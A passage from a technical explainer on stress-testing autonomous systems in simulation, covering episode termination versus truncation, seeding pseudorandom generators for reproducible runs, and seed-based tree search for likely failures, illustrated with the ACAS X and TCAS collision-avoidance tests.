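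A tester can also subtract the logarithm of the highest possible density at each step. The most ordinary disturbance then scores 0 and everything else scores less. In the sensor example, both paths would score −4 because they contain the same two unusual errors. This is a sensible measure of how strange a path is, but it is no longer a probability, since waiting doesn't lower the score.

### Two simulators side by side

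A program that steps two simulators together needs the end of a run to be an absorbing state. Differential stress testing, for example, steps two simulators together to find conditions under which a new system fails and an older one does not. The two runs often end at different steps, and the program cannot stop both when one ends, because the other may still fail and change the result.

The reward that Lee and colleagues use for such a pair includes the log-probabilities from both simulators until both runs have ended. A simulator that finishes first must therefore contribute log 1, which is zero, until the other finishes. Suppose one controller collides at step 2 and another survives to step 3. If the finished simulator kept returning the 1/8 probability of its last disturbance, the pair's reward would fall by a further 2.08 for a disturbance that never happened.

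The final rewards need the same care. A program that checks at every step whether the new system is in a failure state would reward this collision twice, at steps 2 and 3. In a 50-step aircraft encounter, a failure at step 36 would be rewarded 15 times if the other run lasted to the end. The search would then look for pairs of runs that end far apart, which the tester did not ask for.

### Real endings and cut-offs

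So far, every run has ended for a reason that is part of the test. A run can also stop because the tester wants to save computing time or restart the simulator. In that case the simulated world would have continued, so the last state is not really terminal.

The difference matters to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Many such programs estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward still to come from it. After each step they move the estimate towards a target $y$, built from the reward just received, $r$, and the estimated value $\hat v$ of the next state, $s'$:

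$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping. No reward can follow a terminal state, so the program leaves out the second term there. If it also leaves out the term at a cut-off, it wrongly learns that no further reward was possible, when the run had merely stopped.

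Suppose the gap test has a horizon of 10 steps but the tester stops each training run after 3. A program that treats step 3 as the end will estimate the probability of a collision as 3.9%, when the correct figure is 21.9%. A run cut off at a gap of 1 still has a 46% chance of colliding in the remaining seven steps. The correct update adds that 46%, or the best available estimate of it, but the faulty update adds zero.

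The reverse mistake occurs when the time limit is real but the program isn't given the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracted a point, and runs lasted three steps. The ordinary learner received only its position. For a cell two moves from the larger goal, its update rule gives a value of about 31, an average over cases with and without enough time to get there. With one step left, the true value is 0, which the learner gets by staying put. The ordinary learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have time to reach it. A learner that also received the remaining time stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal. A third learner, which kept bootstrapping at the time limit, learned to head for the larger goal, which is the right behavior if time is unlimited.

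They found similar effects with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In a 300-step task, a version that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen had the simulation continued, so a safety test with the same 300-step horizon could have missed the fall. When the aim was to keep hopping indefinitely, a version that bootstrapped at the cut-off trained on 200-step runs and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. These experiments concern robots learning to move, but a program learning to cause failures uses the same updates and can make the same errors.

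The mistake was common partly because of how software reported endings. Gymnasium is an open-source library that gives simulators a standard interface for reinforcement learning. Its predecessor, Gym, originally returned a single signal, "done", whatever the reason for stopping. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a popular learning algorithm handled termination and truncation correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The developers replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and rejected designs that would have let old code keep running with the error unnoticed.

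### When the horizon belongs to the test

The Farama Foundation's current Gymnasium documentation, *Handling Time Limits*, uses "terminated" for an ending that is part of the task's definition and "truncated" for one imposed from outside, so a time limit can be either, depending on whether the task defines it.

The horizon is part of the test when the claim includes it, as in "the probability of a collision within 3 steps". A run that reaches the horizon without a failure has passed, and its value from then on is zero. The search program must track how many steps remain, because a gap of 1 is much less dangerous with one step left than with seven. Lee and colleagues use such a horizon, since a run that reaches the maximum number of steps receives its miss-distance penalty there. Their search identifies each position by the full list of inputs so far, and the length of the list gives the step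 number.

If the tester wants to know about a longer period, or whether the system ever fails, but stops at the horizon for convenience, a run that reaches the horizon is unfinished. Counting it as safe would lower the estimated failure probability. Other endings can also be either true endings or interruptions. On CARLA's leaderboard, running out of time on a route is a failure under the rules, but a lost connection only interrupts the run. The Farama Foundation lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but for a ship whose failure event includes leaving its route, doing so would be a true ending.

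Gymnasium's standard tool for limiting run length runs outside the simulator and reports "truncated" when a run reaches the limit, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*. That label is wrong if the horizon defines the test, in which case the simulator itself should report "terminated" at the last step and the search program should receive the remaining time as one of its inputs.

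A budget can be adjusted freely. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the time limit strongly affected how often an untrained program reached its goal within 20,000 steps, and that programs with more early successes learned better. It recommends tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning method. A tester can likewise tune the length of training runs, as long as they replay and judge the final failure under the test's specified horizon.

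## Controlling the simulator's randomness with seeds

Two runs with the same starting state and ending rule can still differ because the disturbances during each run are random. A tester can repeat the same disturbances by starting the simulator's pseudorandom number generator from the same seed.

### From seed to disturbance

A generator keeps an internal state, which is one or more numbers in memory. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011), describe generators by two functions. The first, $f$, updates the state, and the second, $g$, turns the state into an output:

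$$s_m = f(s_{m-1}), \qquad u_m = g(s_m)$$

Drawing a disturbance takes four steps:

1. At the start, the program turns the seed into the initial state $s_0$.
2. When part of the simulator needs a random number, the generator applies $f$ to its state.
3. It computes an output from the new state, usually a whole number in a fixed range.
4. The simulator converts the output into a disturbance with the right probability distribution.

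A toy generator small enough to follow by hand has a single number $x$ as its state, the seed as its first value, and the update rule

$$x \to (5x + 3) \bmod 16,$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The output is the new state itself. Starting from 0, the generator produces

3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0

and then repeats. Each of the 16 numbers appears once per cycle. To drive the gap example, let outputs 0 and 1 shrink the gap, let 14 and 15 widen it, and let the other twelve leave it alone. That gives the required probabilities of 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4. With seed 9, the first output is 48 mod 16 = 0, so the gap shrinks. The next two outputs are 3 and 2, and the run goes 2, 1, 1, 1.

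Real simulators convert outputs in a similar way. In CARLA, the Traffic Manager module drives the background vehicles. It scales each output to a number between 0 and 100 (*RandomGenerator.h*), which suits settings such as the percentage chance that a vehicle ignores a traffic light.

Continuous disturbances need more arithmetic. The Box-Muller method takes two outputs, scaled to fractions $u_1$ and $u_2$, and computes

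$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2),$$

which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $u_1$ is 0.135 and $u_2$ is 0, $z$ is 2. For a sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, that is an error of 20 centimetres. The Ziggurat method is faster, but it sometimes rejects a number and draws again, so the number of outputs per disturbance varies.

### What a seed fixes

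A seed determines a run only in combination with everything else that affects it:

$$\text{path} = F(\text{initial state},\ \text{seeds},\ \text{system under test},\ \text{software versions},\ \text{settings})$$

The same seed can produce a different path if the sequence of calls, the software or the machine changes. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, guarantees little across different set-ups. According to its *Compatibility policy*, a user should get the same numbers from the same generator, seed and sequence of calls, on the same build of the library, in the same environment and on the same machine. Processors differ in how they handle some decimal arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change every number that follows. Drawing five numbers one at a time may not give the same result as drawing five at once.

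NumPy's former policy, dating from 2008, was to keep the numbers from a given seed the same in every version, apart from rounding and bug fixes. Kern (2018), in *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy*, argued that this policy had blocked faster and more accurate methods without making whole programs reproducible, because the rest of a program also changes between versions. He recommended that anyone who needs an exact rerun use the same version of every piece of software involved, possibly including the operating system.

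JAX, another numerical library for Python, has since made such a change. In *changes coming to JAX's RNG*, JAX developer froystig warned that a new default would make the same seed produce different random numbers. JAX's developers promise stability "in distribution, not in value". The change is harmless for a tester who only wants to estimate a failure probability, since the new numbers are as good as the old ones. But a tester who recorded "collision at seed 4,812" may rerun that seed after the upgrade and see no collision.

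A seed fixes the random numbers, but the disturbances they produce can also depend on the simulator's state. Suppose the obstacle in the gap example is a pedestrian who is more likely to step forward when the vehicle is close, so that outputs 0 to 3 shrink the gap when it is 1, but only 0 and 1 shrink it otherwise. An output of 3 then shrinks a gap of 1 but leaves a gap of 2 unchanged. If a repaired controller stays farther from the pedestrian, rerunning the old seed can give it easier disturbances than the original controller faced.

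In some simulators, the seed also determines the starting state. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2026) used different seeds to generate 1,500 scenarios in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with random road layouts and random starting positions for the other vehicles. A tester who wants to vary only the disturbances needs separate seeds for the scenario and for what happens during the run.

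### Failures that no seed can reach

Suppose a tester gives the toy generator one seed at the start of each three-step run and tries all 16 seeds. None of these runs can produce a collision, even though the failure probability is 3.9%. A collision needs two shrinks within three steps, so outputs 0 and 1 would both have to appear among three consecutive outputs. But output 1 comes seven places after output 0 in the cycle, and output 0 comes nine places after output 1.

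The 16 seeds produce only eight of the 25 possible paths. The fault lies in how consecutive outputs are related. The disturbances look correct individually, since exactly 2 of the 16 seeds shrink the gap at the first step, as they should.

Now suppose the tester supplies a new seed at every step. Seed 9 gives output 0 and seed 6 gives output 1, so using seed 9 and then seed 6 closes the gap in two steps. Drawing each seed at random restores the correct failure probability. But if the tester counts upwards, using seeds such as 4, 5 and 6, a collision is again impossible because 6 and 9 are too far apart.

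| Seeding scheme | Possible choices for three steps | Choices that give a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One seed per run | 16 | 0 |
| Consecutive seeds, one per step | 16 | 0 |
| Random seeds, one per step | 4,096 | 160 (3.9%) |

The generator and the seeding scheme therefore affect which failures a test can find, and a longer horizon only partly solves this problem. With 10 steps and one seed per run, only seeds 9 and 14 lead to collisions. That is 12.5% of seeds, while the true failure probability is 21.9%.

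This is a minor worry with a modern generator. The Mersenne Twister, which CARLA's Traffic Manager uses, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 draws. Researchers also test generators for patterns with BigCrush, a demanding set of 106 statistical tests that examines about 2³⁸ random numbers. Salmon and colleagues accept only generators that pass every test. They point out that passing doesn't prove a generator has no patterns, though it makes patterns that would disturb a driving simulation unlikely.

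The number of available seeds can still matter, because even a generator with a huge internal state can produce only as many different random sequences as there are seeds to start it. *Source code for isaaclab.utils.seed* shows that Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, normally picks a seed between 0 and 10,000 when the user gives none. Suppose a tester let it pick a new seed for every run of a test like the intersection simulated by Wang and colleagues, where about one random run in 160,000 ended in a collision. There would be a 94% chance that none of the 10,001 seeds led to a collision, and once every seed had been used, further runs would only repeat earlier ones.

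A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion different runs from one starting state. About 27,000 of those would contain the one-in-160,000 collision, but one particular path with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would almost certainly be missing. This limit seldom matters for estimating a failure probability, but it could matter to someone looking for the single most likely failing path in a long run, since even that path may be very improbable.

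### One seed per run or one per step

Using one seed per run is the simpler choice and works well for random sampling. The tester can record each run's seed and use it to repeat the run later. But if a run goes wrong at step 30, the tester can't keep the first 29 steps and try something else at the thirtieth, because a different seed changes the run from its first step.

Seeding the simulator at every step lets a tester keep the first 29 seeds and change the thirtieth. Lee and colleagues give their search control of the simulator through a new seed at each step for this reason. Reseeding also limits the effect of one part of the simulator drawing an extra random number, because the generator starts afresh at the next step.

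Using one seed per step makes the record longer and makes the results depend more on how the generator turns a seed into its initial state. A simple method might copy a 32-bit seed into one of the Mersenne Twister's 624 numbers and set the rest to zero. According to NumPy's *Parallel random number generation*, that is a poor starting state, and neighbouring seeds such as 12345 and 12346 would produce very similar numbers. A generator seeded once per run runs long enough to recover from a bad start, but a simulator that reseeds at every step may use only the first few outputs, which are the most affected. NumPy's newer generators avoid this by scrambling the seed first, so that changing any one bit of the seed has about a 50% chance of changing each bit of the result.

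### One generator or a separate stream for each component

Several parts of a simulator, such as the weather, the sensors and the other road users, need random numbers. It is easiest for them all to draw from one generator, but then an extra draw by any component changes which number each later draw returns.

Suppose six pedestrians walk along the pavement beside the vehicle in the gap example. They never enter the road and cannot affect the gap. At each step, the simulator draws one number for the gap and then one for each pedestrian. With seed 9, the gap gets output 0 at the first step, the pedestrians get 3, 2, 13, 4, 7 and 6, and the gap gets output 1 at the second step. The vehicle collides. (The earlier rule that no single seed could cause a collision held only because the gap took every output.)

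Then a developer makes one pedestrian pause to look at a shop window, and the simulator draws one extra number during the first step to decide how long the pause lasts:

| Step | Gap output, original | Gap | Gap output, with one extra draw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (shrink) | 1 | 0 (shrink) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 (shrink) | 0, collision | 8 (stay) | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 9 (stay) | 1 |

The collision has disappeared, although nothing that could affect the vehicle has changed. If the developer had also modified the brakes, they might naturally have credited that change.

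A change to the controller can also cause an extra draw, even if the simulator is unchanged. For example, a repaired controller may brake earlier, which may lead the driver behind to make another random decision about changing lanes. Every later disturbance then shifts, so the tester is no longer comparing the two controllers under the same conditions. The Ziggurat method can have the same effect if a change in the run alters how often it rejects a number. *JEP 28845* (jakevdp, 2025), a design proposal for JAX, describes the same problem in neural networks, where replacing a layer with one that draws differently changes the random numbers of every later layer.

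A shared generator also makes results depend on the order in which components run. If two components run at the same time on different processor cores, whichever reaches the generator first takes the next number. To repeat the run, the program would have to force them into a fixed order, which loses some of the benefit of running them in parallel.

A separate generator for each component removes most of these problems. If the gap and the pedestrians each had their own stream, the pause would change only the pedestrians' later numbers. Kern recommends creating a generator with a known seed and passing it to the functions that need it, instead of relying on a hidden global generator. Scientific Python's *SPEC 7 — Seeding Pseudo-Random Number Generation* sets out a similar change for other scientific libraries.

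Separate streams do need different seeds. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists a default of 0 for the "noise_seed" setting of its GPS-like position sensor. Two such sensors left at the default would start from the same seed, and if they draw numbers in the same order, their errors will rise and fall together. Averaging the two readings would then not reduce the error, and the test would make the car's navigation look worse than it is.

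### Splittable and counter-based generators

Even when a component has its own stream, an extra draw from that stream shifts the component's later numbers. For example, if the simulator draws an extra number for the gap at step 1, the gap gets a different number at step 2. The tester would like to look up the gap's random number for step 2 directly, regardless of what else the program has drawn.

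A counter-based generator works this way. Ordinary generators have a complicated update rule and do little to the state before they output it. Salmon and colleagues reverse this. The update merely adds 1 to a counter, and the complexity goes into a function that scrambles the counter:

$$x_n = b_k(n)$$

Here $n$ is the counter, $k$ is a key that selects a stream, and $b_k$ is a scrambling function based on methods from cryptography. The program can compute the thousandth number without computing the 999 before it. In the gap example, the key could combine the run's seed with a label for the component, and the counter could combine the step with the draw's position within that step. An extra draw at step 1 would then not change the numbers for step 2.

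A poor scrambling function can make some failures unreachable. If a program used the toy rule to scramble the step number, successive outputs would always differ by 5 (mod 16), and the collision would be unreachable for the same reason as with consecutive seeds. Salmon and colleagues' generators pass the BigCrush tests and provide at least 2⁶⁴ separate streams.

They first used the approach in molecular simulations on a specialised parallel computer. An ordinary generator such as the Mersenne Twister has a state of about 2.5 kilobytes, so giving each of a billion particles its own would take about 2.5 terabytes. A counter-based generator can compute a particle's random numbers from the particle's identifier, so it needs almost no memory, and the results don't depend on how many processors share the work. A driving test with a dozen random components needs little memory with either kind of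 generator, and the main gain there is that the numbers stay aligned when someone changes the code.

A splittable generator lets a program make new streams as it goes. JAX's default generator is both splittable and counter-based. Each random function receives a key and always returns the same number for the same key. In an example from the library's documentation, key 0 gives 0.947667 however many times the program uses it. To get a new number, the program splits the key into two new ones, which JAX computes by scrambling the old key with the counters 0 and 1:

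$$\text{split}(k) = (b_k(0),\ b_k(1))$$

A simulator could split its run key into one key for the traffic and one for the sensors, then split the traffic key again for each vehicle. JAX can run those parts in any order without changing their random numbers.

The danger of using a key twice by mistake is that two vehicles with the same key will make identical random choices, and the program will run without an error message. The proposal by jakevdp addresses this with an optional generator that keeps a key and a counter and advances the counter at every draw. The generator is harder to misuse, but each draw again depends on how many came before it, so an extra draw shifts the later ones.

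### Duplicate runs on parallel workers

Testers often spread simulations across many processes, called workers, and can easily repeat simulations by accident. The most basic mistake is to give every worker the same seed. A hundred workers then produce a hundred copies of the same runs, and a tester who counts them as independent will be far too confident in the result.

Testers often try to avoid this by adding the worker's number to a main seed, a method that NumPy's documentation labels unsafe. With main seed 100, ten workers numbered 0 to 9 use seeds 100 to 109. If the tester changes the main seed to 101 the next day, the workers use seeds 101 to 110, and nine of the ten runs repeat the previous day's work. The tester believes there were 20 independent runs when there were 11, and a single collision at seed 105 appears in the results twice.

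Workers' random sequences can also overlap when their seeds differ. All the toy generator's seeds lie on one cycle, so a worker that starts from seed 9 produces 0, 3, 2, 13, and one that starts from seed 0 produces 3, 2, 13, 4, which is the same sequence one draw ahead. In a generator with a very long cycle, randomly chosen starting points are almost certain to be far apart, but a weak method of setting the initial state can still produce related streams.

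NumPy's remedy is to seed the generator with a list containing the worker's number and the main seed, such as [7, 101], which the generator mixes together. NumPy also has a "spawn" function that creates new streams from an existing one. By NumPy's estimate, the chance that any two of $n$ streams coincide is about $n^2 \times 2^{-128}$, or $2^{-88}$ for a million streams. With random 32-bit seeds, 100,000 runs have a 69% chance of including at least one duplicate pair, though one duplicate among that many runs hardly affects an estimate. Isaac Lab's default range is a greater concern because about 120 launches give an even chance of a repeat.

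It is better to combine the main seed with the run number than with the worker number. If worker 3 is slow, another worker may take over run 58. The run should still get the same random numbers, and a tester should be able to repeat it on a laptop without recreating the group of workers.

### What commonly escapes the seed

A function called "set seed" usually controls one generator, and a simulation may contain several, along with other sources of variation that do not look like random number generators at all. Lee and colleagues assume that all the simulator's random processes depend on the seed they supply. A tester has to make that true by going through the possible exceptions:

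| Source | What it can change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system under test | Random choices in its planner or neural network | Seed its generators separately |
| Libraries | Vehicle types, starting positions, sensor noise | Seed every library, or pass each function its own generator |
| Hash ordering | Which object receives which random number | Sort objects by a fixed identifier |
| The system clock | Default seeds, time limits, the length of a step | Use simulated time and explicit seeds |
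| The operating system's random source | Any generator created without a seed | Give every generator a seed |
| Start-up code | Anything drawn before the seed takes effect | Seed before creating the world, and again after a reset if the simulator requires it |

The system under test can also behave randomly, which is easy to overlook because testers think of randomness as part of the simulated world. Many motion planners, for example, try random manoeuvres and choose the best. If such a planner is supplied as a compiled program with no seed setting, the tester cannot control its random choices and should not expect runs to repeat exactly.

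Libraries' random number generators are independent, so seeding one does not seed the others. Isaac Lab's seeding function seeds the generators in Python, NumPy, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the simulation library Warp. A tester who adds another library with its own generator has to seed that one too.

Hash ordering is a less obvious source of randomness. Programs often store objects in a structure that arranges them by a hash, a number computed from each object's name or contents. Python computes the hashes of text differently each time it starts, unless the user sets the environment variable PYTHONHASHSEED. Suppose two cars share the toy generator with seed 9, and the program goes through a set of their names, giving output 0 to the first car and output 3 to the second. On the next launch the order may reverse, and the obstacle moves closer to the other car instead. CARLA's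 developers changed Traffic Manager to sort vehicles by their ID numbers, which keeps the order the same.

The clock can affect a simulation even when it isn't used as a seed. Osikowicz and colleagues give the example of one computer that takes 10 seconds to simulate one second and another that takes 2. If a program updates the traffic lights once per real second, it will update them ten times per simulated second on the slow computer and twice on the fast one. Similarly, a planner that searches for the best manoeuvre until a real-time limit expires will consider fewer options when the computer is busy.

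### What a user has to set in CARLA

To reproduce a run in CARLA, a user may have to do much more than choose a seed. A server runs the simulated world, and one or more client programs send it commands. By default the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, and each simulated step lasts as long as the server took to compute it. The same braking command can therefore reach the car at a different moment in each run.

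CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, CARLA's *Traffic Manager* and the tutorial CARLA's *Traffic manager* together give the settings for a repeatable run:

1. Switch the world to synchronous mode, in which the server waits for a signal from the client before every step. Only one client should send that signal.
2. Choose a fixed time step, such as 0.05 seconds. With the default physics settings, it must not exceed 0.1 seconds.
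3. Reload the world with these settings already active, and do so again before every run. Otherwise small differences can arise in the physics or the timing of traffic lights.
4. Put Traffic Manager into synchronous mode as well, and give it a seed with the function "set_random_device_seed". Repeat this after every reload.
5. Seed Python's own generator if the script uses it.
6. Send commands in batches, because an overloaded server can occasionally lose a command sent on its own.

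The fifth item, the seed for Python's random number generator, is easy to miss. The tutorial uses Python's generator to choose the vehicle models and where they start, while Traffic Manager uses its own generator for choices such as which way a vehicle turns at a junction. If a tester seeds only Traffic Manager, different vehicles may start in different places in each run. A tester can also keep the Python seed and change the Traffic Manager seed, so that the same cars start in the same places but drive differently.

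Sensor noise and the driving software need seeds too. According to CARLA, its procedure ensures the same outcome in every run, but Osikowicz and colleagues found that repeated runs of a CARLA benchmark still differed.

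## Searching for likely failures by choosing seeds

When seeds control a simulator's random events, a program can choose the seeds instead of drawing them at random. In adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues used on aircraft, a search program supplies a seed at each step of a run and uses the run's score to choose seeds more likely to cause failures in later runs. Engineers have since applied the method to cars, ships and flight software. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for space missions, names it as a way to find dangerous scenarios for adaptive space systems.

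### The objective and the reward

The goal is the most probable path that ends in a failure. If $E$ is the failure event and $T$ is the step at which the run ends, the search has to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

In the gap example, the answer is the two-step collision, with a probability of 1/64. An uneventful run of three "stay" disturbances is far more probable, at 27/64, but the constraint rules it out.

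A program that learns from rewards needs a single number to maximize, so Lee and colleagues replace the constraint with a reward in three parts:

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended safely} \\ \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. Because the logarithm is increasing, the failing path with the largest product of probabilities also has the largest sum of their logarithms. Lee and colleagues mistakenly justify this step by the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, and the step doesn't depend on its curvature.

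Swapping the product for the sum preserves the ranking only among paths with the same final reward. Between a collision and a safe run, the ranking depends on the size of the bonus. The table uses the smallest gap as the miss distance:

| Disturbances | Outcome | Total, no bonus | Total, bonus of 2 | Total, bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay, stay | Safe | −2.86 | −2.86 | −2.86 |
| shrink, shrink | Collision | −4.16 | −2.16 | 5.84 |
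| stay, shrink, shrink | Collision | −4.45 | −2.45 | 5.55 |

Without a bonus, the uneventful run has the highest total, so the search would return it as the best path. Any bonus above about 1.6 ranks every collision above every safe run without changing the order of the collisions.

Even that bonus may be too small to guide the search, which scores a seed by the average result of the runs that pass through it. Suppose the disturbances after the first step are random. With a bonus of 2, runs that begin with a shrink average −3.80 and runs that begin with a stay average −3.49, so the search would at first favour leaving the gap unchanged. With a bonus of 10, the averages are −2.05 for a shrink and −3.37 for a stay, so the search would favour moving towards a collision. Log-probabilities add up over the run, so a longer horizon usually needs a larger bonus.

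A heavy penalty for safe runs has the same effect. In their crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues gave a collision a final reward of 0 and a safe run −10,000, minus another 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

### A simulator that accepts only seeds

Many simulators do not let a search program read or set their state. For these, Lee and colleagues define a seed-action simulator, which keeps its state hidden and accepts only a seed at each step. It has the same three functions as the crosswalk test. Initialize resets the simulator, and IsTerminal reports whether the run has ended. Step seeds the random number generator with the given seed, draws a disturbance and advances the simulation. It then returns the probability or density of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

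Searching by choosing seeds suits large simulators, which often consist of many modules that each keep their own memory. Gathering all that memory into one state that a search program can read and write may take a lot of work, while setting a seed is usually easy. If the modules have separate random streams, the simulator can derive a seed for each stream from the one it receives.

Moss and colleagues point out that the search can treat the system under test as a black box, but it still needs the simulated environment to supply the probability of each disturbance.

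A search program can return to a hidden state by replaying the seeds that led to it. With the toy generator, seed 9 shrinks the gap from 2 to 1. The program cannot read or set the gap, but if it calls Initialize and then Step with seed 9, the gap is 1 again, and the program can try any seed for the second step. The list [9] therefore identifies that state, and a longer list identifies a later one. This works only if the same seeds always lead to the same state, since otherwise the search would average results from different states.

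### How the tree search works

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree in which each node is a list of seeds, with the empty list at the root. At each node, it records the number of visits and, for each seed tried there, the number of tries and the average reward from that step to the end of the run. Each iteration of the search is one complete run from the starting state.

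**Selection.** At a node already in the tree, the program picks the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the seed's average reward, $n$ is the number of times the program has tried the seed there, and $N$ is the number of visits to the node. The square root is large for seeds with few tries, and the constant $c$ sets how much that counts. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and $c$ is 3. A seed with an average of −3 over 50 tries scores −2.09, while a seed with an average of −5 over only 4 tries scores −1.78. The program picks the second seed, because four tries say little about it.

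**Widening.** Before each selection, the program adds a new random seed to the node only if the node has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. Without this limit, the program could try a new seed on every visit, since a 32-bit seed has over four billion possible values. It would then never return to a promising seed, and the search would be no better than random sampling.

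**Rollout.** When the run reaches a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, the program adds the list as a new node. It then finishes the run with seeds drawn uniformly at random, so the remaining disturbances occur with their ordinary probabilities.

**Update.** After the run, the program goes back through the nodes it passed and updates the average for each seed it selected:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{q - Q}{n}$$

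Here $q$ is the total reward from that step to the end of the run, and $n$ now includes the latest try.

**Keeping the best run.** The tree doesn't store the seeds used in a rollout, so the search could lose a collision it finds there. The program therefore keeps a separate copy of the complete seed list with the highest total reward so far. The search outputs this list, and replaying it reproduces the failure.

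In the gap example, seeds 6 and 9 shrink the gap and the other 14 do not. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the first run uses seeds 4, 9 and 2. The gap goes 2, 2, 1, 1, and the total reward is −3.65. In a later run, the program tries seed 9 first and then draws seed 6 in the rollout. The vehicle collides, the total reward is 5.84, and [9, 6] becomes the best list.

The average for seed 9 as a first step also rises, so the program picks it more often. This makes further collisions easier to find, because a run that continues at random from a gap of 1 has a 22% chance of a collision, compared with 3.9% for a run from the start.

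### The search for near mid-air collisions

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it when Lee and colleagues tested the compiled prototype.

The pilots' choices about how to fly were the only source of randomness in the simulator. The sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones usually after three. While an instruction was active, it determined the aircraft's vertical movement, but the pilot's turns and changes of speed remained random.

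The search ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. In a separate set of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 iterations each, it found 25 near mid-air collisions.

In one of the two-aircraft encounters, ACAS X instructs the first aircraft to climb while that aircraft is still above the second. The aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot responds, so the first then climbs towards the second from below. ACAS X reverses its instruction, but the pilot again responds after a delay, and the near mid-air collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft are also turning towards each other, which leaves less time to react. Lee and colleagues found that most of the failures, like this one, had several causes.

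The comparison with random sampling gave both methods equal computing time. An equal number of runs would have favoured the tree search, which does extra calculations to choose its seeds. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions and returned paths with higher total rewards. The higher rewards are weaker evidence than the collisions, because the tree search is designed to maximize reward.

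The results became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted as the next standard in September 2018.

### Finding where a new system does worse than an old one

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handles. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a near mid-air collision was about a fifth less likely with ACAS X than with the system it replaces, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Lee and colleagues wanted to find the encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not.

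Differential stress testing searches for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS prevents the collision. It steps simulators of both systems together, giving each the same seed at every step. The pair behaves like one larger seed-action simulator, so the tree search needs no changes. A tester could also search for ACAS X failures alone and replay each one with TCAS, but much of that search could go into encounters that neither system can resolve.

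The ACAS X run receives the usual final reward, and the TCAS run receives it with the sign reversed, so a TCAS failure adds $-R_E$ and a safe finish adds the miss distance. The bonus $R_E$ therefore has to be large compared with the miss distances as well as the log-probabilities. Suppose ACAS X keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet apart and TCAS keeps them 6,000 feet apart. The final rewards add up to 5,000, although neither system has failed. If ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart, they add up to $R_E + 600$. The bonus must exceed 4,400 for the failure to rank higher.

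Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

| System that should fail | Paths with a near mid-air collision, out of 27,000 | Starting states they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues note that TCAS had 39% more failures, which agrees with earlier random simulations. Counting starting states is fairer than counting paths, because several of the ten paths from one encounter may be nearly identical. By that count, the split was 10 to 22, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time if both systems were equally likely to fail in this way.

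Developers can learn more from the individual failures than from the counts. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. The instruction to level off came too late because ACAS X tends to wait longer than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts. TCAS resolved the same encounter by warning both aircraft earlier.

In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying brought them closer. It then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and the near mid-air collision occurred at the third crossing. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them.

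The shared seeds don't guarantee a controlled comparison throughout, because the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour once the two systems give different instructions. A tester should check that the old system avoided the collision because of its instructions, not because its pilots happened to fly differently.

### What "most likely" means in practice

The search returns the best path it has found, which may not be the most likely failure. In theory, this kind of tree search converges on the best path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but it is not guaranteed to find that path in 2,000 iterations.

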